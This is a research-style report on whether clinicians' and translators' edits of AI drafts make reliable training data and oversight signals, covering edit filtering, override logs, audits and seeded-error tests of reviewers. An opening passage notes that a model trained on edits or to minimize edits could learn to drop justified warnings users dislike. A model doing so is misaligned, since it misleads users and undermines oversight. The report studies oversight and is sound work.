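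People who edit a text usually have to use it afterwards, so they may be harder to flatter than people who rate a chat. But they can still remove things they would rather not read. If users regularly deleted justified warnings from a model's drafts, the model would learn to leave the warnings out, whether it was trained by imitation, by preference learning, or to minimize users' edits.

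## Which edits show a fault in the model, and can they be separated from the rest?

A developer could avoid some of these problems by training only on edits that correct the model's mistakes, if it could reliably identify those edits. Jeong and colleagues, who all have ties to the scribe company Abridge, tried to find a way to do this for clinical documents.

The researchers started with real edits to notes that an AI scribe had drafted for clinicians in more than 50 specialties, covering 30,000 patient visits between 2023 and 2026. They looked at the "assessment and plan", where the clinician gives a diagnosis and sets out the next steps. A language model flagged 57% of the edited notes as containing an ungrounded edit. One of the researchers then reviewed 20 visits by hand and confirmed 80% of the flags, so they estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained one (80% of 57%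 is 45.6%). Because this check was so small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a third to a half. Even a third would be too many for a developer to ignore, and the figure could be higher than a half if the language model overlooked ungrounded edits in other notes.

### Sorting the edits

A draft and its final version usually differ in several places and for several reasons. Jeong and colleagues split the differences into atomic edits, the smallest changes that each serve a single purpose. If Anna's clinician had changed both the greeting and the dose, those would be two atomic edits. Logs don't record why an edit was made, so they used a language model to guess the purpose from the text.

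The researchers then sort atomic edits in three ways. First, an edit is clinical if it changes the medical content and non-clinical if it changes only layout or style. A clinical edit may correct a fact, add something missing, cut something inessential, make a term more specific ("antibiotics" becomes "vancomycin") or change how certain a statement sounds. Second, a clinical edit is grounded if the information given to the model supports it, and ungrounded if not. Third, an edit is general (the researchers say "global") if most clinicians would make it, and personal if it reflects one clinician's habits, such as a preference for bullet points. Most non-clinical edits are personal, but clinical ones can be too, because clinicians differ in how much they hedge and how much detail they keep.

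A corrective edit does not always show a fault in the model. If a clinician corrects Anna's dose from 50 mg to 5 mg and the model had the prescription, the edit is grounded and the model made a mistake. If the clinician knew the right dose only from a phone call, the same correction is ungrounded, and the fault lies in the information the hospital gave the model. The hospital could fix that by supplying what was missing.

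A correct and important edit can therefore be worse training data than a cosmetic one. Training on changed greetings may leave a model with a greeting some clinicians dislike, but training on doses that its input doesn't support may teach it to make up doses.

### Training with and without unsupported edits

To test this, Jeong and colleagues needed edits they could share and manipulate, but hospitals do not publish real ones. They therefore built a partly artificial set from 5,821 hospital stays in MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. Three small language models used the notes made before discharge to draft the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay. A larger model, GPT-5.5, then edited each draft in place of a clinician. It first changed the facts to match the summary that the patient's real clinician had written,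 then changed the style to match.

Every fact that GPT-5.5 added came from a real clinician, although no clinician had edited the drafts. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and considered them all reasonable.

GPT-5.5 also sorted the edits, classing about 60% of the atomic edits in Llama 3.1 8B's drafts as grounded, 28% as ungrounded and 11% as non-clinical. The researchers could then revert any type of edit by removing added text, restoring deleted text or swapping the original words back in. They trained each model to imitate three versions of the edited summaries: one with all the edits, one without the ungrounded edits, and one without the ungrounded or personal edits.

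For one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, they also tried removing only some of the ungrounded edits:

| Training data for Qwen | Overlap with clinicians' summaries in medical terms (0–1) | Claims supported by the record | Accuracy rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.253 | 90.0% | 3.4 |
| All edits | 0.380 | 75.3% | 1.9 |
| 30% of ungrounded edits removed | 0.382 | 78.3% | 2.2 |
| 50% removed | 0.372 | 81.1% | 2.4 |
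| 75% removed | 0.376 | 82.8% | 2.7 |
| All removed | 0.371 | 88.0% | 3.3 |

Training on all the edits made Qwen's summaries much more like the clinicians', but the share of unsupported claims rose from 10% to almost 25%. Removing the ungrounded edits reversed most of that increase and kept over 90% of the gain in overlap. A developer who compared these two models only on overlap with the clinicians' summaries would still have chosen the one trained on all the edits, because it scored slightly higher, even though it was much less accurate.

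The other two models followed the same pattern. After training on all the edits, overlap rose from 0.229 to 0.359 for Gemma 3 4B and from 0.290 to 0.363 for Llama, while their accuracy ratings fell by 0.18 and 0.97 points. After training without the ungrounded edits, Gemma's accuracy rating rose from 2.3 to 3.2.

Jeong and colleagues reasonably take the steady improvement down the table as a sign that even an imperfect filter helps. But removing three-quarters of the ungrounded edits recovered only a little over half of the lost accuracy, so a filter that misses a quarter of them would leave much of the harm in place.

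Eight nurse practitioners compared the summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight of the ten, they judged that the untrained models stuck to the record better than the models trained on all the edits. The models trained without ungrounded edits did better than the untrained ones in three cases, equally well in six and worse in one. With personal edits also removed, the trained models did better in five, equally well in one and worse in four. Ten stays are too few to say which filter is better, but the harm from training on all the edits is fairly clear.

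All three models again became less faithful to the record when the researchers trained them on summaries that clinicians had written from scratch, so the problem is not specific to editing. Clinicians write down what they know, including things they learned from undocumented conversations. Some of the apparently unsupported facts may also have come from notes missing from MIMIC-III, so the experiment probably overstates how often clinicians go beyond the record.

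### How reliable is the sorting?

The filter can only be as accurate as GPT-5.5's labels. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on whether an edit was clinical in 75% of cases. On whether an edit was grounded, it agreed with them in 78% of cases for Gemma's drafts, 80% for Qwen's and 75% for Llama's. It agreed with them on whether an edit was general or personal in only 13 of 25 cases (52%). Random labelling would have matched the experts about as often, because GPT-5.5 had labelled about half of those edits personal.

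Experts also find it somewhat hard to tell general edits from personal ones. The three nurse practitioners who judged each edit all agreed on this for 64% of edits, compared with 84% when deciding whether an edit was clinical.

The poor labels make another result hard to interpret. Qwen and Llama matched the clinicians' summaries better when the researchers removed only the ungrounded edits than when they also removed the personal ones. Jeong and colleagues suggest that some edits labelled personal were useful for training. But if the labels were close to random, the stricter filter must have removed many edits that most clinicians would have made. The result may therefore be weak evidence about whether real personal preferences are worth learning from.

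The choice of labelling model also mattered. When Claude Opus 4.8 sorted and filtered the same edits, its decisions to keep or revert them matched GPT-5.5's for about 82% of edits under the looser filter and about 70% under the stricter one. Training Qwen on Claude's selection still helped, but Qwen's share of supported claims recovered only to 83.5%, compared with 88.0% using GPT-5.5's selection. This may be because GPT-5.5 had written the edits and could classify them more easily. Real clinicians' edits could be harder for either model to classify.

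### Necessary and preferential changes in translation

Translation researchers have studied a similar problem for longer. Many translators now do post-editing, which means correcting a machine's translation instead of starting from scratch. Researchers distinguish necessary changes, which fix the meaning or grammar, from preferential ones, which replace one acceptable wording with another.

Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, studied five Finnish translation students who corrected a machine translation of a BBC web page. The students had instructions to use as much of the machine's text as possible and aim only for correct meaning and grammar. Even so, 271 of the 679 words they edited (40%) did not need changing. Most of these unnecessary edits were harmless, but 36 introduced an error.

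The type of edit helped indicate whether it was necessary. About 80% of the changes to word order and 70% of the deletions were unnecessary, compared with 16% of the insertions. This is partly because Finnish word order is fairly free and pronouns are often optional, so a developer could not apply the same rule to English.

Professional experience may reduce unnecessary changes but doesn't seem to eliminate them. Koponen and Salmi cite a 2013 thesis by de Almeida on how post-editing relates to professional experience, in which 16% to 25% of the changes were preferential, depending on the language.

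Whether an edit is necessary also depends on the job. The machine's Finnish text switched between the singular and plural forms of "you". Koponen and Salmi classed edits that fixed this inconsistency as unnecessary, because the students were doing a quick correction. They note that consistency would matter more in a full edit. A developer who reused labels from one kind of job for another would therefore discard some edits that the new job requires.

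People often disagree about which texts need correcting. For *skLEP* (2025), a set of language tests in Slovak, a native speaker selected 30 translated items for correction. Other annotators looked at these items and 30 that the speaker had left alone. They agreed that 29 of the untouched items were fine, but thought that only 14 of the selected items needed correcting. Kappa was about 0.43, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The corrections nearly always improved the text, so a change that other people consider unnecessary can still be an improvement.

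Agreement was higher in *Confident but Wrong* (Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), a study of translations from English into Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka. The professional editors could make stylistic changes but did not have to. A language model labelled 49.5% of their edits to literary texts as purely stylistic. Three native speakers checked 100 examples and reached a kappa of 0.70.

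Wijesiri and colleagues then trained several models to correct translations by imitating the edits. On the literary texts, every model moved the translations further from the editors' versions. In a sample of 200 passages that human editors had changed, a trained model left 71.5% unchanged and matched the human version in only 4%. On news and Wikipedia articles, where the edits were more consistent, the model's changes helped.

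The researchers suspect that the mixture of corrections and stylistic changes caused the failure, although literary texts differ from news in other ways. The test also penalised a trained model for choosing a phrase that was as good as the editor's but different.

Filtering the training data to make the edits more consistent didn't solve the problem. When a penalty discouraged the model from departing from the original translation, it did no better on the literary texts, at any strength tested, than leaving the translation alone. The model's own confidence couldn't be used to find its good edits either. Relaxing the penalty where the model was confident gave worse results than applying it equally everywhere.

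Filtering may have worked better for Jeong and colleagues because they could check edits against the patient's record. A program can look for a dose there, but it has no comparable record for checking whether a sentence in a novel needed a different word. Their filter was least reliable for personal edits, where the patient's record doesn't help either.

The total amount of editing is still a rough guide to quality. Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research* describes an experiment in which editors who were told to avoid preferential changes edited human translations less than machine ones. Comparisons between languages are less informative. *DivEMT* (2022) found that translators' editing effort seemed to correlate poorly with automatic quality scores.

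### Why clinicians change AI drafts

Clinicians seem to make fewer stylistic edits than translators. Guo and colleagues coded 713 edits, some in more than one category. Tests, procedures or other orders were involved in 40.0% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Terminology was involved in 11.6% and language style in 7.2%.

The figure for style probably understates cosmetic editing. It covers only changes in politeness and in how certain a statement sounds, though some changes in certainty are substantive. Clinicians also frequently shortened notes or rearranged them into lists, but these edits had no category of their own. The eight coders reached an average kappa of 0.568, so they often disagreed about how to classify an edit.

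The texts alone could not show why clinicians made these changes, so members of the same team asked them. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians who used Abridge's scribe. The number who mentioned each reason was as follows:

| Reason for editing | Clinicians who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Making the note more professional or quicker to read | 26 |
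| Adding detail that their specialty needs | 25 |
| Meeting billing, legal and evidence standards | 25 |
| Correcting errors of fact, transcription or attribution | 17 |

These are counts of people, so they don't show how common each kind of edit is. Some errors were serious. In one case the scribe recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. But many edits met requirements that the scribe could not have inferred from the conversation. A neurosurgeon, for instance, had to make sure the note showed how many weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried, because insurers require this before approving an operation.

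The interviews also show that the same kind of edit can have different causes. Several clinicians said that the scribe turned their tentative remarks into firm diagnoses. When they change "due to" to "likely due to" for this reason, they are correcting a mistake that a developer could confirm from the recording. Another clinician writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling lupus out, as legal protection in case the patient turns out to have it. Both edits make a statement less certain, and they look the same in a log. A filter would need the recording to tell them apart, and even that might not be enough if the clinician had said nothing about the matter aloud.

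Additions raise the same difficulty, and they can make up most of the editing. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added 18,140 words to 248 notes and deleted only 2,274. Some of the added words may describe things in the recording that the scribe left out, which would be a fault in the model. Others may describe what the doctor saw or decided after the recording ended. The word counts do not separate the two.

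Some edits reflect the needs of a particular group, rather than those of all users or the preferences of one editor. *Editing with AI* describes nine ophthalmologists who answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, sometimes by editing a language model's drafts. One of their main kinds of edit adapted generic answers to Indian medical practice and their patients' expectations. Most of their colleagues would probably make similar changes, but training a worldwide model on these edits would make its answers worse for patients elsewhere.

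Editing also varies by specialty. According to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words in a note, compared with 8.3% for family doctors. If a developer pooled all the edits, the specialists would have a disproportionate influence on the model. Family doctors would then receive drafts that suited them less well, even if every edit was right for its own note.

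What an edit log shows may also change over time. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* noticed that an upgrade had made the drafts more formal, and that a later version repeated diagnoses less often. Edits to fix informal wording or repeated diagnoses would presumably become rarer. But clinicians also make fewer edits when they stop bothering to fix a fault, so a decline does not prove that the drafts have improved. Guo and colleagues did not measure changes over time in their study of 713 edits, and they warn that clinicians may edit differently as they gain experience with a scribe.

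### Errors that nobody edited

A filter can only keep or discard the changes people made, so it can't catch an error that nobody changed. In Anna's letter, Jeong and colleagues' stricter filter would probably treat the new greeting as personal and revert it, leaving the model's original draft with the wrong 50 mg dose. The looser filter would keep both "Dear Anna" and the wrong dose.

Missed errors are common enough to matter. Post-editors failed to make an essential change in 11% to 15% of the cases that de Almeida analysed. Koponen and Salmi's students left 36 words uncorrected that needed changing. More than half of those omissions came from the student who edited the least, who also had the highest share of edits that were both correct and necessary, at 64%. A developer who wanted clean training data might well have favoured this student's edits, even though they left the most errors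 uncorrected.

*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) found that training a model to imitate corrected translations also made the original faulty translations more likely, even though they were not in the training data.

Jeong and colleagues' experiment could not measure this risk well. Their simulated clinician added every medical detail the real clinician had included, which made it more thorough than a busy person would be. But it was also instructed to keep specific findings that appeared only in the draft, because clinicians vary in what they mention. If a model had invented a finding that the real summary neither mentioned nor contradicted, the simulated clinician could have left it in. The filter would not have removed it either, because there would have been no edit to inspect.

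Filtering can even restore an error. Suppose the record given to the model has an outdated dose of 50 mg, and Anna's clinician corrects it to 5 mg after a phone call with her. Nothing in the record supports the correction, so the filter would change the dose back to 50 mg. The filtered letter might be the better training example, because it would teach the model to follow its sources, as the developer wants. But it would contain a wrong dose, so the letter that was sent would remain the better guide for Anna.

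## How can an edit control be designed and tested so that its record is informative?

Two hypothetical reviewers each check the same 1,000 AI-drafted letters, 50 of which contain a serious error. Reviewer A edits 600 letters and corrects 10 of the errors. Reviewer B edits 45 letters, and every edit corrects one of the errors.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 60% | 4.5% |
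| Edits that corrected a serious error | 1.7% | 100% |
| Serious errors caught | 20% | 90% |
| Serious errors missed | 40 | 5 |

A manager who went by the override rate would think A was the more careful reviewer, although A missed eight times as many errors. The rate is misleading because it depends on three things at once:

override rate = (share of outputs with an error × share of errors corrected) ÷ share of edits that correct an error

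For A, the share of edits that correct errors is (5% × 20%) ÷ 1.67%, or 60%. If A's edit rate rose next month, the system might be making more errors, A might be catching more of them, or A might be changing more greetings. The manager would need to measure two of these three quantities separately to know which.

### Override rates as a warning sign

For fifteen years, US regulators encouraged banks to treat overrides as evidence against a model. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines an override as staff using their own judgement to ignore, alter or reverse a model's output. The regulators wrote that a model often needs revision if its override rate is high or if overrides consistently improve its performance.

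A bank would pick out different reviewers depending on which of these two signs it used. Reviewer A overrides often, but hardly any of A's edits reveal a serious error, while reviewer B overrides rarely and improves the letter every time. The second sign is therefore better, although a bank can use it only if it finds out how the overridden decisions turned out.

The regulators also warned that staff are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A loan officer who earns a commission, for example, would probably question a model's refusals more than its approvals. An approval that nobody overrode would then be weaker evidence that the model was right.

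In April 2026 the regulators replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which does not mention overrides. They still recommend comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and listening to its users. But the new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover a language model that drafts a bank's letters. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) has stricter rules, which require banks to analyse whether weaknesses in a model caused the overrides and to report overrides to senior management and the board.

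Hospitals have much more data on overrides, because their software warns doctors about possible problems with their orders, such as a drug the patient may be allergic to, and doctors can override a warning by going ahead anyway. The doctor writes the order and the software checks it, which is the reverse of what happened with Anna's letter, but the log is just as hard to interpret.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. In one study, doctors overrode 93% of alerts about doses, and 88.8% of those overrides were appropriate. In another, they overrode 78.2% of alerts about patients' kidney function, but only 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate. Both override rates are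 high, but the first seems to reflect mainly a problem with the alerts, and the second a problem with how doctors responded to them.

Even a record of which alerts doctors overrode may not be informative. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) examined 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. The log recorded 200 as overridden and 182 as followed. Only 7% of the overridden alerts and 7.7% of the followed ones were clinically appropriate, so the log did not help distinguish appropriate alerts from inappropriate ones. Park and colleagues chose to study types of alert that doctors often overrode, which helps explain why so few were appropriate.

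The log was also wrong about what the doctors had done. Many had removed the prescription that triggered the alert, then entered it again within 48 hours. When the researchers counted these cases as overrides, the total rose to 355, so doctors had not really followed at least 155 of the 182 alerts.

A sudden change in the override rate is a reason to investigate, but the cause may lie outside the system. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 of about 1,500 alerts at Mayo Clinic accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Overrides of one of these alerts, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection, rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. Interviews with clinical staff suggested the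 cause was Mayo's recent decision to stop requiring everyone to wear masks. Of the eight alerts with steadily high override numbers, the hospital kept four mainly to satisfy regulations, so overrides alone would not have been a good reason to remove them.

### What angry comments revealed

Doctors at Partners HealthCare in Boston could type a comment when they overrode an alert. The comments were meant for audits, and nobody routinely used them to fix alerts. Then a student researcher noticed that some of the comments sounded very frustrated.

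In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) investigated the 120 alert rules that had received at least ten comments. They compared a sample of the comments with patients' records and with each rule's logic. They classed 62 rules as broken because the alert had appeared at least once when the rule's own logic should have prevented it. Another 13 rules did not use important information in the patient's chart. Together, these 75 rules made up more than a quarter of the 282 in use.

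One rule warned doctors when a patient on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium. It also triggered an alert when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. Doctors complained that these patients' potassium was fine. After the hospital fixed the rule, alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule recommended a beta blocker for patients already taking one, carvedilol, because the software had filed it under a different class of drug.

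The researchers then tried three ways of ranking the rules to put the faulty ones first. They measured each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Rules ranked by | AUC | Faulty rules in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| How often doctors left a comment | 0.487 | 8 |
| Share of comments with angry words or punctuation | 0.723 | 16 |
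| Share of comments flagged by a trained classifier | 0.738 | 17 |

Twenty rules picked at random would have included about 12 faulty ones. How often doctors commented was therefore useless for finding faulty rules, but what they wrote was quite informative. The simple list of angry words did nearly as well as the classifier, which needed hand-labelled examples. Partners began sending its alerts team all of each day's comments the next day, with the angry ones highlighted.

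These results may slightly overstate how well comments reveal faults, because the researchers found the faults by following up what doctors had written and may have missed some that nobody complained about. Comments also don't help when an alert fails to appear, since the doctor has nothing to override. Similarly, a clinician who doesn't notice the wrong dose in Anna's letter won't complain about it.

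### Asking for a reason

Two hospitals in Saudi Arabia required doctors to give a reason each time they overrode a medication alert, but the reasons recorded were mostly uninformative. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied more than 4.4 million alerts, of which doctors overrode 95.2%. For each override, the doctor had to choose an option from a menu and could then type an explanation. In 37.7% of cases they chose "no overridden reason selected", and in 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert. They typed something in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

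The number of alerts was probably part of the problem. A doctor who ordered 9 mg of warfarin as several tablets of different strengths could trigger several warnings about duplicate drugs, and would have had to justify each override. Doctors at Partners could leave the comment box empty, so they probably used it mainly when they had something to say.

The reasons offered in an override menu also affect how informative the record is. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of 742 overrides, doctors said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. These answers postpone the decision without showing whether the recommendation was right. The menu's only option for disagreeing was "other", though some doctors did disagree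 in their written comments. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) found that doctors often gave an alert's inaccuracy as their reason for overriding it, and recommended that hospitals improve the options.

For an AI draft, a short menu could be enough:

- The draft was wrong.
- I know something the system wasn't told.
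- I prefer it this way.

A developer could train on the first group of edits, use the second to learn what information the system lacks, and keep the third out of the general training data. People will sometimes choose the wrong option, but they know things about their edits that a language model can't infer from the text. For example, Nvidia's editors had to summarise their changes, which helped the company discard feedback that the editors had ignored.

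Requiring a reason also makes it more tempting to leave an error alone. Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula for when people intervene gives a rough estimate of the effect. In the earlier example, a clinician who knew that a dose was wrong would correct it 98% of the time. Suppose a new greeting has a value of 1 on the same scale and takes effort equal to 0.5, so the clinician changes it with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%. If giving a reason adds 1 to the effort, the clinician would correct the dose 84% of the time and change the greeting 31% of the time. The requirement would prevent more than half of the cosmetic edits, but also about one in seven of the corrections.

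Asking about a random tenth of edits would do much less harm. It would add 0.1 to the expected effort, and the clinician would still make the correction 97% of the time. These numbers are invented, and a real organisation would have to measure how many corrections it lost by asking. It would also need someone to read the answers, as Partners discovered.

### Separate controls for style and substance

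An interface can collect some of this information without asking the user questions. A drafting tool could separate the controls for a letter's greeting, tone and length from those for the diagnosis, dose and next steps. The log would then record which kind of change the clinician made. Sorting edits by type afterwards is harder, as Jeong and colleagues found with personal edits.

Separate controls would probably produce cleaner data, but none of the studies described here tested this. Some edits would be hard to classify, such as a change from "due to" to "likely due to", and even a greeting can contain a serious error. Clinicians in a hurry would also use whichever control was easiest. The log should therefore record which control the clinician used, and developers shouldn't assume that every edit made with a style control is cosmetic.

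Designers would also have to leave the substance open to changes, or they would have built a cosmetic control.

### Judging before seeing the draft

In Agudo and colleagues' experiments, people who judged a case before seeing the AI's wrong rating did better at first, but lost much of that advantage after they reviewed the rating. A system that asks for a first judgement should therefore save both that judgement and the final edit.

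For instance, Anna's clinician could enter the dose before the draft appears. The software could then compare the two doses and flag the mismatch between 5 mg and 50 mg, so the clinician would no longer have to notice the error in the letter. Even if the clinician ignored the warning, the log would contain evidence against the draft.

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends "cognitive forcing steps" for actions with serious consequences. These steps, such as committing to an answer first, make people think before they can accept an output. The article also recommends that reviewers justify their decisions in their own words. It is a perspective on existing research and tests neither idea, and the nonsense entries from the Saudi hospitals show that requiring justifications can fail badly. The article does cite several studies, including one by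 Buçinca and colleagues, as evidence that explaining the AI's output does not reliably prevent overreliance.

Asking clinicians to enter information before they see the draft adds work, and if they had to write the whole letter first, the draft would be pointless. They could instead enter only the few most important facts, or enter them only for a random sample of letters. But a sample would catch few errors. If clinicians entered the dose first for 50 of the 1,000 letters in the opening example, those letters would contain only two or three of the 50 errors. For dangerous drugs, it may be worth asking for the dose first in every letter.

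### Auditing the outputs nobody changed

An organisation can check some unedited outputs to find out what the lack of an edit means. The auditor needs to look up the right answer, such as the dose in the prescription, because rereading the letter would repeat the original review.

If Reviewer A chose which letters to edit at random, about 30 of the 50 errors would be in the 600 edited letters and 20 in the 400 unedited ones. The error rate among the unedited letters would be 5%, the same as before the review, and an auditor who checked 100 of them would expect to find five errors. Reviewer B left 955 letters unedited, five of them with errors, and an audit of 100 of these letters would have a 57% chance of missing all five.

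Auditors should check edited letters too. A corrected only 10 of the 30 errors in the edited letters, so the other 20 would remain despite edits such as a new greeting or a shorter sentence. An audit of unedited letters alone would miss these 20, which are half of the errors that A left behind.

Audits take a lot of expert time. Alsaidan and colleagues had two pharmacists check 307 overridden alerts out of more than 4.2 million. Small samples can be falsely reassuring, since finding no errors in 100 letters is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. Experts also disagree. In Park and colleagues' study, agreement between reviewers (kappa) was only 0.47 on whether an alert was clinically relevant and 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded appropriately. Experts should find it easier to agree on whether a dose is wrong, if the prescription is clear.

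### Recording what the user could see and change

A developer can't tell what options a user had from drafts and final versions alone, so the log should also include the model version, which parts of the letter the software locked, and what information was on the screen. For example, if the clinician could change the dose but the prescription was on another page, an unchanged dose is weak evidence that it was right.

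These details correspond to two of the four conditions for effective oversight that *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) takes from Sterz and colleagues. A reviewer must have the power to intervene and enough information to recognise a problem. The other two conditions are that the reviewer is in a fit state to do the job and wants to do it properly. An interface can't easily record those, although a long series of very quick approvals might be a sign of fatigue.

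The log should also record what happens to the output after review. Park and colleagues found the re-entered prescriptions only because they looked at what doctors did over the next 48 hours. In Anna's case, a phone call the next day to correct the dose would be much better evidence of an error than anything in the edit log.

Recording all this takes no clinician time, but it involves monitoring clinicians closely. They may object, especially if managers use the log to judge their performance. The log can also be misleading, because a clinician may open the prescription without reading it, or may know the dose by heart without opening it.

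### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

A more direct way to measure how well reviewers catch errors is to plant known mistakes among the outputs. These seeded errors are like the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers.

With 20 seeded errors each, we would expect Reviewer A to catch four and Reviewer B to catch 18. The 95% confidence intervals for their true catch rates would be about 6% to 44% for A and 68% to 99% for B. Twenty seeded errors each would therefore be enough to show that B is better at catching them, even though A edits 13 times as many letters.

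Seeded errors can also help estimate how many real errors there were:

real errors ≈ real errors corrected ÷ share of seeded errors caught

Reviewer A corrected 10 real errors and catches 20% of seeded ones, while reviewer B corrected 45 and catches 90%. Their edit logs look different, but dividing each reviewer's corrections by their catch rate gives the same estimate of 50 real errors.

Testing reviewers with seeded errors works only if those errors are as hard to catch as real ones. Obvious mistakes would make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are. Mistakes taken from earlier drafts are more realistic than invented ones, but the organisation only has examples that someone eventually found. Reviewers may also be more careful if they know about the test, or come to expect more errors than normally occur.

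The software must stop any letter with a seeded error before it reaches a patient, even if the reviewer approves it. Developers also need to keep these letters out of the training data, or they'll be training the model on deliberate mistakes.

### A direct test of cosmetic controls

Researchers can test whether a cosmetic control makes people less careful by seeding errors in the material they review. Suppose that 80 clinicians each review 50 invented patient letters, five of which contain a wrong dose. All of them can see the prescription, and can either approve a letter or return it with a note about what is wrong. A random half can also change the greeting and sign-off, but both groups have the same power to stop a serious error.

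Each group of 40 clinicians would see 200 seeded errors. If the group without the cosmetic control caught 60% of them and the group with it caught 45%, the difference would be 15 percentage points. Its standard error would be:

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.049

The 95% interval would run from about 5 to 25 points. That would be good evidence that the control made people miss errors, though the effect could be fairly small or very large.

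This calculation treats the 200 errors as independent, but some clinicians are more careful than others. If results for errors seen by the same clinician have a correlation of 0.2, the interval widens to between 2 and 28 points. With only ten clinicians per group and 20 errors each, it would run from about −6 to 36, and the experiment could not rule out that the control had no effect. Recruiting more clinicians is therefore better than giving each one more errors.

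A small effect would be much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 55%, the experiment would need about 1,500 seeded errors per group, even if the errors were independent. Finding no significant difference in the smaller experiment would therefore not show that cosmetic controls are safe.

The researchers should also count how many correct letters each group returns, because a clinician who returned every letter would catch every error. They should measure how long people spend on each letter too. If clinicians with the control spend their time on greetings and run out of time to check the doses, giving them more time might help. A third group with a full text box would show whether any harm comes from editing in general or from the limits on what people can change.

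A second stage could test whether the feedback gets worse. The researchers would train two copies of the same model, each to imitate the letters one group approved, this time leaving the seeded errors in. If neither group returned any correct letters, 4.3% of the letters approved by the group without the control would have a wrong dose, compared with 5.8% for the group with it. If the models reproduced these rates exactly, the researchers would have to test more than 3,000 new letters from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A program could check the doses against the prescriptions, so this would take little work. But because training is partly random, the researchers would probably need to train several copies of each model.

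### Does the extra effort put people off?

The main objection is that people may stop using a system that demands too much effort. Letting people adjust an algorithm slightly made them much more willing to use it, and requiring them to give reasons could undo that gain. If the system is more accurate than its users, as it was in the forecasting experiments, feedback might then improve while decisions get worse.

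Checking can be unpleasant. Faas and colleagues asked people with experience in psychology or computer science to oversee an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases, and they wanted to feel that they were contributing meaningfully. These small workshops explored people's experiences and did not measure which approach caught the most errors.

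However, most of the measures described here take little or none of the user's time. Better logs and audits take none, and seeded errors take only a little. Requiring users to give reasons, or to record their own judgement before seeing the output, is more of a burden, so it makes sense to do this for a sample of outputs or for the most dangerous decisions. Acceptance is also a poor goal when the system makes serious errors that users could catch, and some extra effort from them may then be worthwhile.

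An organisation could also keep its cosmetic controls but exclude their data from the oversight signal. Anna's clinician could still change the greeting, and the software could remember that preference for the clinician's next letter. But the organisation would leave the edit out of the override rate, the general training data, and the evidence it uses to meet its legal duties on human oversight. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were happy to use an adjustable model even though nobody was learning from their adjustments, so there is little reason to think that excluding the data would make the control less attractive.

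If the organisation deleted only the change to the greeting, the log would show that the clinician had accepted Anna's letter, including the wrong dose, without any edits. The developer should therefore also leave out the unchanged text, unless there is separate evidence that somebody checked it. This would discard a lot of data, much of it correct. To lose less, the developer could keep the letters in which a program has matched the dose to the prescription.

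If the experiment showed that clinicians catch fewer wrong doses when they can change the greeting, excluding the data could protect the model, but patients would still be at risk from the missed errors. The hospital would have to change the control itself, for example by making it available only after the clinician has confirmed the dose.
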